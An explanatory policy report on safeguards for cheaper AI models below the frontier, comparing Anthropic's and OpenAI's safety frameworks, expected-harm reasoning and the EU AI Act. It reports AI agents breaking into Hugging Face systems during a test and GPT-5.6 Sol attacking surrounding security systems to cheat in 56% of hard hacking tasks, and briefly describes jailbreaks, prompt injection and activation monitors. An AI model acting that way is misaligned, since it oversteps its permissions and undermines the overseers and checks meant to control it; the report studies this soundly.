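# Setting protections for AI models released below the frontier

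## Model tiers, safeguards and two ways of setting them

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, sell them in families, with a flagship that is the most capable and expensive model and cheaper, faster models for everyday work. Developers also protect their models against misuse, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and these protections can differ within a family. In October 2025 the American developer Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that its tests had found only limited risk of the small model helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

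In the same announcement, Anthropic promoted Haiku 4.5 for high-volume work. The model wrote code about as well as Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Anthropic also described using its models together, with Sonnet 4.5 breaking a complex problem into steps and directing several copies of Haiku 4.5 to work on them in parallel. A customer who gave a task to Sonnet 4.5, the more heavily protected model, could therefore have much of it done by Haiku 4.5.

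Haiku 4.5 was of limited use to someone making a weapon, which was a reason to give it lighter safeguards. But it was also cheap, available to every user, and used as an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code editor, over many steps), and these were reasons to reconsider. Developers face this choice whenever they release a cheaper model.

### Why developers sell tiers, and at what price

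A larger language model does more arithmetic for each token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. That makes it slower and more expensive to run, and much paid work does not need it. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends the current small model, Haiku 5.5, for classification, extraction and routing, and the flagship, Fable 5.2, for demanding reasoning and long agentic tasks. Google sells Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for high-volume agentic tasks and translation. Low prices also create work that nobody would have paid for before. In explaining the pricing of its GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI said large-scale document analysis can become economical to run broadly.

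The tiers also work together. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* suggests that Fable or Opus plan a job and hand subtasks to Haiku, the same arrangement the company described a year earlier.

The table gives prices in early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Terra's price is double its rate in OpenAI's Flex service, which charges half the standard price. Luna's price comes from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*.

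| Model | Input | Output | How many times cheaper than the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | (flagship) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | (flagship) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 80 |

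Output from Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, 80 times as much as output from Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.50. Haiku costs five times as much for longer prompts, which cuts the ratio to 16. The gap used to be narrower. Haiku 4.5 launched at $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens, and Opus 4.1, at the top of the range, cost fifteen times as much, at $15 and $75.

Developers usually keep the details of how they train a small model private, but the general methods are well known. A small model has fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can train one from scratch, train it on text that a stronger model wrote (distillation), or remove parameters from a large model and retrain what remains (pruning). In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Haiku 5.5's training only in outline, as using a mix of public and private data that includes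 synthetic data from other models. Whatever the method, a new small model often matches an old large one. Anthropic reports that Haiku 3.5 surpassed Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks.

### Three meanings of "below the frontier"

Calling a model "below the frontier" can mean any of three things, and each has different implications for how much protection the model needs.

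"Below the frontier" may mean that the model is less capable than its developer's best. This compares only one developer's models, and the gap can be tiny. On the index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 got 167.93 and Opus 5.5 got 169.12. An overall score can also hide a larger gap in the field that matters. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 at developing new chemical or biological weapons, and released it with narrower safeguards for that reason.

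"Below the frontier" may mean that a model is less capable than the best in the world. Even a developer's flagship can be below the frontier in this sense. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the best model with freely downloadable parameters in late May 2026 and scored about 80% as high as the leading model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This comparison matters for judging how much a release adds to the danger, because an attacker can use other available models instead.

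Or they may mean that the model falls below a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Haiku 4.5 was below the frontier in all three senses, but Haiku 5.5, released a year later, is not. Anthropic describes it as "not at the frontier" but treats it as meeting CB-1, the threshold at which a model could give real help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna, as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. "High" is the lower of OpenAI's two danger thresholds.

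Frontier models improve every few months, while the threshold for dangerous capability mostly stays fixed. A small model that trails the flagship by a steady margin will therefore eventually cross that threshold too. Haiku went from ASL-2 to CB-1 in a year, and its price fell tenfold over the same period.

### Kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests, answers or the model's internal activity and flag or block dangerous content. With fallback, a blocked request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. Monitoring across conversations detects patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Account checks verify who a customer is, so that a developer can reserve sensitive abilities for people it trusts. Access limits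 restrict a model, or some of its functions, to a chosen group. Permission limits control what an agent may do without a person's approval. Weight security protects the model's parameters from theft, since a thief could run the model without the developer's filters.

Developers already vary these measures between models at the same level of danger. OpenAI put all three GPT-5.6 models in the same risk category, but its launch summary lists the new classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway, only for Sol and Terra. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but Fable 5, which is on general sale, has classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5, which is available only to selected users, does not.

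Fallback is awkward for the cheaper, less capable models, since it sends them the requests that a flagship's classifiers have just flagged. Most of these requests will be harmless, because classifiers make mistakes, but as a group they are more suspicious than the cheaper models' ordinary traffic.

### Capability, exposure and expected harm

Under a capability-based approach, a developer sets safeguards according to the worst harm a model could help someone cause. If tests place the model below the danger threshold, the developer can release it with lighter protections, whether it will have a thousand users or a hundred million. Under an exposure-based approach, the developer sets safeguards according to how many people and systems use the model, at what price and with what permissions. A modestly capable model that reads the email of millions of people would then need strong protection of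 some kind, even if it could provide no information about pathogens. These approaches are tendencies, and a developer can follow both.

One piece of arithmetic covers the two. For any one kind of harm, over a year say:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes the harm happen × size of the harm

Attempts are efforts to misuse the model, which make up a small and unknown share of its use. The chance that the model's help makes the harm happen depends on what would have happened without the model. It is zero for someone who would have succeeded anyway or who fails despite the help. For the gravest harms, this chance is the product of several chances. OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that safeguards can break the chain at more than one of them.

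A developer with a capability-based policy considers how large the harm would be and how likely the model's help is to cause it. If that likelihood is close to zero, so is the expected harm, however many people try. A developer with an exposure-based policy starts from the number of attempts. Price matters because a cheaper model lets an attacker try more often for the same money. Permissions affect how likely the model's help is to lead to harm, since an agent that can send money or delete files can complete the harmful act without a person's help. Under either policy, the developer then mostly adjusts the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards.

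The dispute is over whether a weaker model's help is almost never decisive or merely less often decisive. In an invented example, people try to misuse a flagship model 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts get past its safeguards, and the help then causes the harm in 2% of those cases, which gives 0.2 harms a year. A small model with lighter safeguards attracts 10,000 attempts, 10% get through, and its help is twenty times less likely to be decisive, at 0.1%. That gives one harm a year, five times as many as the flagship. With ten times the attempts and ten times the rate of getting through, the small model is safer only if its help is more than a hundred times less likely to cause the harm. That might well be true for designing a novel pathogen, but it is hard to believe for writing fraudulent emails.

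Multiplying the average chance of getting past a filter by the average chance of making use of the answer probably understates the danger, because a skilled attacker is likely to be better than a novice at both. Attempts also don't rise in proportion to ordinary traffic, because someone who wants a weapon will look for the strongest model they can get, while a fraudster with a million messages to send will look for a cheap one. Traffic is a better guide to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, because each agent that opens a web page with hidden instructions adds another attempt.

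A developer that sets safeguards by exposure has to keep measuring it, because exposure can also change while the model stays the same. For example, the price of Gemini 4 Argon on Google Cloud doubled from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 when a promotion ended on November 30, 2026.

### What is known about use by tier

Few usage figures have been published, and several of them suggest that cheap models are not the most widely used. Arguments for protecting these models more heavily often start from the opposite assumption.

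For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February 2026 and found that Opus, then its most capable class of model, accounted for 51% of use by paid accounts on Claude.ai. The report does not divide the rest between Sonnet and Haiku, and the figure leaves out free accounts.

Business spending gives a more mixed picture. Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments in the United States, can see which models its customers buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, at only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. By September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Opus, Fable and Sol together made up 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some firms had set company-wide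 defaults that steered staff away from the flagships, but the growth came from the middle tiers, Terra and Sonnet. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, took only 1.0% of July spending on Anthropic's models, while Opus 4.8 took 28.0%, according to a Ramp breakdown reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Spending figures understate the use of a cheap model, but price alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

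A model can be "below the frontier" because it trails the world's best model or because it trails its own developer's flagship. Tunguz used the first meaning in calculating that about 84% of tokens among the top named models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, went to models that scored more than 10% below the best of the week. Those models could include another company's flagship. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gave shares for Anthropic's range alone, estimating that on November 27, 2026, the day after Thanksgiving, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 together had 67% of Claude tokens on the service and Haiku 5.5 had about 12%. The two figures can both be right, and the 84% is not evidence that developers' lower tiers outsell their flagships.

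OpenRouter's rankings are also incomplete because they leave out traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenRouter warns that they don't measure users or spending either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the service's data by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a falling share for models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai questioned that finding in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. One reason to doubt it is that the data exclude the use of small models that companies run on their own computers.

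Counting people might give a different result from counting tokens, because one programmer running agents all day can use more tokens than a great many people asking for recipes. For some harms, the number of people matters more. OpenAI gave free users Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and let only subscribers choose other models. Free users of Claude.ai can select Haiku 5.5. The share of agent work that cheap models do is just as uncertain. Ramp reported in late November that most business spending on AI still goes to work that people direct and supervise, but even a large number of Haiku agents would hardly show up in a measure of spending at ten cents per million tokens.

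None of these sources counts users by tier or covers all of a developer's traffic. The claim that a cheaper model is "more widely deployed" than the flagship is an assumption, and the developer has to check it against its logs for each model.

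## What developers' safety frameworks require of a model below the frontier

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer links dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. Developers write these policies mainly for their strongest models, but the policies also cover less capable ones. For a less capable model, the developer has to decide whether it needs its own assessment or can rely on work already done on a stronger model, and which protections it gets. These decisions are separate, since a model that needs no new assessment can still need strict protections.

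The frameworks deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophes such as those that threaten human existence or destabilize global systems. Ordinary fraud and spam fall well short of either standard, and the companies handle them under other rules.

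### Safety levels under Anthropic's version 2

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, version 2.2 of its policy was in force. The first version, from 2023, had used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) as a label for both models and safeguards. Anthropic changed this in October 2024 to fit safeguards to specific abilities rather than broad categories of model. After that, ASL-2 and ASL-3 referred to sets of safeguards, and a model that reached a capability threshold needed the stricter set. Two models from the same family could therefore be released under different levels, as Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were.

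To keep a model at the lighter level, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the thresholds. The company also scheduled a new round of thorough testing after either a fourfold rise in effective compute (which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency) or six months of improvements made after the main training run. Neither trigger depends on how many people use a model or what they pay for it.

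Anthropic did consider the number of users in one decision. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the danger at its weapons threshold came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. If the danger depends on the number of users, a cheap and popular model that reaches the threshold deserves at least as much protection as an expensive one. But this argument does not justify adding protections to a popular model that has not reached the threshold.

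### Reports on every model since version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future levels of ability, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The policy keeps ASL-3 as a name for protections already in place. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

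Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all the models it offers to the public, including the cheapest. The report must include evidence about the models' abilities and behavior, a description of their safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk. A small model thus gets some scrutiny even if nobody suspects it is dangerous. Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, so much of the evidence about a small model could come from a larger model in the same group.

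Outside that schedule, a new public model needs its own published analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public. A model below the frontier will therefore hardly ever qualify, even if it is much more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable". If a small model were released just after a Risk Report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered it. Until then, it would have only its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.

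The same idea shaped an earlier promise by Anthropic. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research ability, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which meant that a cheaper model below that mark did not need one.

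An analysis of a stronger model can set an upper limit on a weaker model's capabilities, but the weaker model may still cause more harm if its safeguards are lighter. A trigger based only on capability does not account for differences in safeguards.

Anthropic's next Risk Report should show whether the company has lightened a cheap model's protections, because the report must cover the safeguards on each model and how well they work. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard there, it must keep to that practice or report noteworthy changes, which makes it harder to reduce protections quietly. Anthropic must also commission an external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research. Together, the reviewers receive every section, including those on smaller models.

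### Use and price in Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic lists four thresholds for protections, in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". They apply to any AI system that meets them, whether or not it is a flagship, and are separate from the criteria for which systems get a new analysis.

The two weapons thresholds depend only on a model's ability. Haiku 5.5 meets CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. For models at CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, exemptions for trusted users, and a continuing search for jailbreaks.

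The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Anthropic then plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 that cover a wider set of uses. Two thresholds let the company protect models in one family differently, as it did when it gave Sonnet 5.5 narrower safeguards than Opus 5.5. Neither threshold depends on a model's price or number of users.

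How people use a model matters much more to the threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic applies this threshold to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceptively. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Since reliance and access depend on how people use a model, and the ability required is only moderate, a model below the frontier could in principle cross the threshold because an organization gave it more access, even if the model itself did not change.

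Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors, and later to governments and other high-stakes settings. A million small agents that each manage one person's email have a great deal of access between them, but they probably do not fit this description. Crossing the threshold does not trigger a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic plans to describe its systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports, but includes measures such as restricting what models may do inside a company only in its recommendations for the industry.

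Anthropic's threshold for automated research takes price into account. One way to reach the threshold is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This has little bearing on a small model today, because the ability needed is so high, but it shows that a developer can include price in a threshold.

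Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks. This is a notable gap for the cheaper models, because low prices most help attackers who launch many attacks.

### Scale in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has a cyber threshold. Under its framework, it tracks three fields in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It chose them by five criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk must also be "net new", which means that the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.

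A model that only made an existing attack far cheaper could therefore create a new risk in OpenAI's sense. But OpenAI uses this criterion to choose which fields to watch. The protection a particular model needs within those fields depends on whether it reaches the High or Critical level. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

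Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic relevant training, in creating known threats. OpenAI says the danger is that attacks become more likely and more frequent. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the definition could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

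The ambiguity matters for a cheap model. Suppose a model's help would let one novice in 10,000 succeed. If 100 novices try, the expected number of successes is 0.01, and if 10,000 try, it is one. On the demanding reading, which requires most novices to succeed, the model is below High in both cases. On the loose reading, it is High in both. Neither reading accounts for how many people are likely to try, which is the only difference between the two cases.

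OpenAI's cyber threshold includes scale in its definition. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. OpenAI is concerned here with a larger volume of the attacks that already happen. The threshold refers to the scale of attacks rather than of the model's use, so a model can be High before anyone outside the company has tried it.

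OpenAI's definition doesn't mention price, although cost would fit there because the price of skilled labor is one of the bottlenecks. A model that runs an attack for a few cents removes more of that bottleneck than one that needs hundreds of dollars. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related objection, that models might greatly strengthen human hackers well before they automate anything. A cheap assistant that helped thousands of criminals work faster but could not complete an attack alone might do a lot of damage while staying below High.

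Some harms that depend heavily on volume fall outside OpenAI's framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion as a category because it did not meet the framework's criteria. The company handles political manipulation through its product rules and by investigating influence campaigns, and argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly across many users.

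### What a cheaper OpenAI model may skip

OpenAI applies its safety framework to any new or changed release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold if no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes how a release could lead to severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent that harm, and how well they work. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it covers distilled models and small updates only if their abilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly.

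A footnote goes further. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High, models it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from that one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Quantizing means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

The exemption made sense in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A weaker copy of a model that is not dangerous is probably not dangerous either. The footnote does not help once the parent model is classified as High. The developer then needs evidence about whether the copy has kept the dangerous ability, which it may have lost. OpenAI avoided this question with GPT-5.6 by treating the whole family as High.

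A developer can also save work on a cheaper model by reusing existing safeguards. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because those built for earlier models carry over. But if a developer drops one of them, the earlier report no longer describes the product. This matters for GPT-5.6 Luna because OpenAI's launch summary listed the new classifiers that monitor internal activity for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. OpenAI could defend the difference by pointing to Luna's lower ability, but it would need to make a separate argument for Luna.

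Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. A small model whose scores stay below preset levels can skip the deep dive, which is slower and more expensive.

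For a model that reaches High, OpenAI's committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's abilities, the harm they could lead to, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not list the number of users among these considerations. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

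In OpenAI's framework, how widely a model is used matters when the company assesses its safeguards. OpenAI may argue that its monitoring would stop misusers before the harm reached an unacceptable scale. To support this argument, the company suggests measuring how quickly it fixes new jailbreaks and how many accounts its testers can open without detection. It also lists rate limits as a possible safeguard. All of these relate to volume, and a model with many more users would put more strain on the monitoring.

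*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any level of danger, because OpenAI never states how certain it has to be. OpenAI also suggests using the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases as evidence that users cannot get dangerous help out of a model. The paper argues that this may not be good evidence where a single determined team could do unacceptable harm. The number is more useful when the danger comes from a hundred teams and a few successes would be tolerable, so by this reasoning it is better evidence of protection against high-volume cybercrime than against biological weapons.

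According to the same critique, misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a fair argument for lighter protections, and wide use strengthens it by giving the company more chances to notice early cases. But it depends on the company monitoring its cheap models as closely as its expensive ones.

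The closest thing to a rule about exposure is OpenAI's provision for models already on sale. A model can come back under the company's framework if the conditions of its release change significantly and the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and adding significant new features. Giving a cheap chatbot control of a browser could well count, and OpenAI lists limits on an agent's internet access and credentials among its safeguards against a misaligned model. The examples don't include a price cut or a jump in the number of users.

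### Extra monitoring for the strongest models

OpenAI has since added safeguards beyond its 2025 framework, which also depend on a model's capability. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new monitoring system and announces that the company will revise the framework. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, when either involves tools and a model "of Sol capability or higher".

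The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which is one reason to reserve it for the most capable models. The proportion might well be higher for a small model, because an investigator that reads its work needs the same computing power however little the model itself uses.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) extended similar monitoring to customers' use of "Astra-class models". Astra was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity, but the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse in OpenAI's tests. The company gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether they would cheat. Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

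OpenAI had a reason to put the stronger monitoring on Astra, which could do far more damage if it misbehaved. The 56% also comes from a simulation with Sol's production safeguards switched off, so it does not describe how Sol acts for customers. But the results show that how much harm a model could do is separate from how likely it is to try, which a capability threshold does not account for. An older or cheaper model can be more likely to try.

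Other documents from 2026 do not change this emphasis. When OpenAI published a separate framework on legal requirements in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would not cover the training of most small models.

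### How far exposure enters

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is worded more like an expected-harm calculation. It defines its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, so this definition could account for how many people use the model. But Google checks whether a model has reached these thresholds by testing what it can do, and those tests don't account for the number of users.

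In a hypothetical case, a developer has a small model with a million users that falls just short of every weapons and cyber threshold. The developer halves the price, and a year later the model has fifty million users. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a rule that clearly calls for more protection because of that growth. If the developer lets the model control a browser, OpenAI's rule on changed conditions might apply. If a large AI company gives the model much of its internal work, Anthropic's misalignment threshold might apply. If the next version is slightly more capable and reaches CB-1 or High, it needs the stricter protections even if few people buy it.

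| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | All public models, through regular Risk Reports, and some internal ones | Releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing report covers |
| What triggers a new assessment? | A public model significantly more capable than all those already analyzed | A new frontier model, an unexpected rise in ability or a significant change in release conditions |
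| What may a weaker model skip? | A separate published risk analysis at release | New safety measures, if it derives from a model below High; deep dives, if its automated scores are low |
| Does the number of users count? | Not directly; heavy reliance on a system counts toward the misalignment threshold | Not in the thresholds; indirectly, through monitoring and rate limits |
| Does price count? | Only in the threshold for automated research | Only in choosing which risks to track |
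| Does use as an agent count? | Access and autonomy count toward the misalignment threshold | New features can trigger a reassessment; limited permissions count as a safeguard |

Giving so little weight to exposure is defensible for biological weapons, because few people try to make them and a cheap model has little appeal for that purpose. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, because OpenAI defines High in terms of removing the limits on scale, and cost is one of those limits. A developer that applied this definition consistently would measure how much a successful attack costs with each of its models, as well as whether the model can carry one out.

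## What the law requires: computing power, capability and number of users

Developers can change their own safety frameworks, but some of the same duties are now law in the European Union and California, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Legislators need a clear test of which models a law covers, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computing power used in training. The EU also has a test based on the number of users, which neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's has.

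### Computing power and reach in the EU

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

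The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. However, developers can estimate it fairly easily because it combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data.

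A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the line. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 1.8 × 10^25, which is over. The line can therefore fall between a developer's small model and its medium one.

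A distilled model's total can include computation done by a larger model, because the Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a flagship model with a trillion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of training text for a small model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 10^25 operations. Training a small model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including those 5 trillion, takes another 6 × 10^24. The total of 1.6 × 10^25 puts the small model over the threshold, though its training alone would not.

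The European Commission can still designate a model below the computing-power threshold as one with systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission notes in its published answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Two of the criteria concern how widely a model is used. One is high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. A cheap model that a large developer sells to businesses across Europe could probably pass 10,000 business users easily.

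Passing 10,000 does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk group. It settles one criterion, and the Commission must still weigh the others and make a decision. Article 51 lets the Commission act on a model's impact, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. The developer of a popular but weak model could therefore argue that its model lacks such capabilities and cannot pose a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that this reading would leave the words "or an impact" without a purpose. The Commission has not yet tried to use this exposure test, so it is unclear how effective it would be.

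No designation based on reach has come to light so far. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models only on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The first test of those powers concerned incidents at AI labs (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

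### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer whose small model falls in the systemic-risk group may still qualify for lighter requirements. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the conditions. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. The conditions apply to each risk separately, so a small model might qualify for lighter requirements on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

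The developer first chooses a "safe reference model", usually a stronger model of its own. That model must have gone through the full risk assessment with acceptable results, and a report must have gone to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also be used, although today's small models probably outscore most of those. The developer must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

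The developer then examines the ways the new model could cause the harm, and must find none that differs materially from the reference model's. Next it runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks. The new model must not score higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small gains that add no material risk. Last, the developer looks for known differences in design, abilities, tendencies, permissions or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and for any other reason to think the risk is higher. It must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information.

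If the model passes, the developer can skip independent outside evaluation before release. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterward or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates required for its most capable models. It must still do its own assessment of the model, justify the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents.

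Lower test scores are thus not enough. If a developer gives a small model weaker filters than the flagship, that is a difference it must look for in the last step, and it would have to show that the model's lower ability makes up for it. OpenAI would have to address this for GPT-5.6 Luna if it relied on Sol as the reference model.

A large number of users could also count against the small model. The Code lists the numbers of business users and end users among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with access to tools and the ability to run many copies in parallel. It treats some risks as growing with a model's reach. If a cheap model has ten times as many users as the reference model, its developer may have reason to think such a risk has materially increased, even if all the model's scores are lower.

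The developer must also update its report after release when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives the example of a material change in how people use the model. For a small model that gains many more users after a price cut, this requirement is closer to a rule about exposure than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. But the Code still puts capability first in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, while other measures are optional.

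If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or to complete every step the comparison let it skip. Six months is a long time for a cheap model. Anthropic, for example, replaced Haiku 4.5 after about a year.

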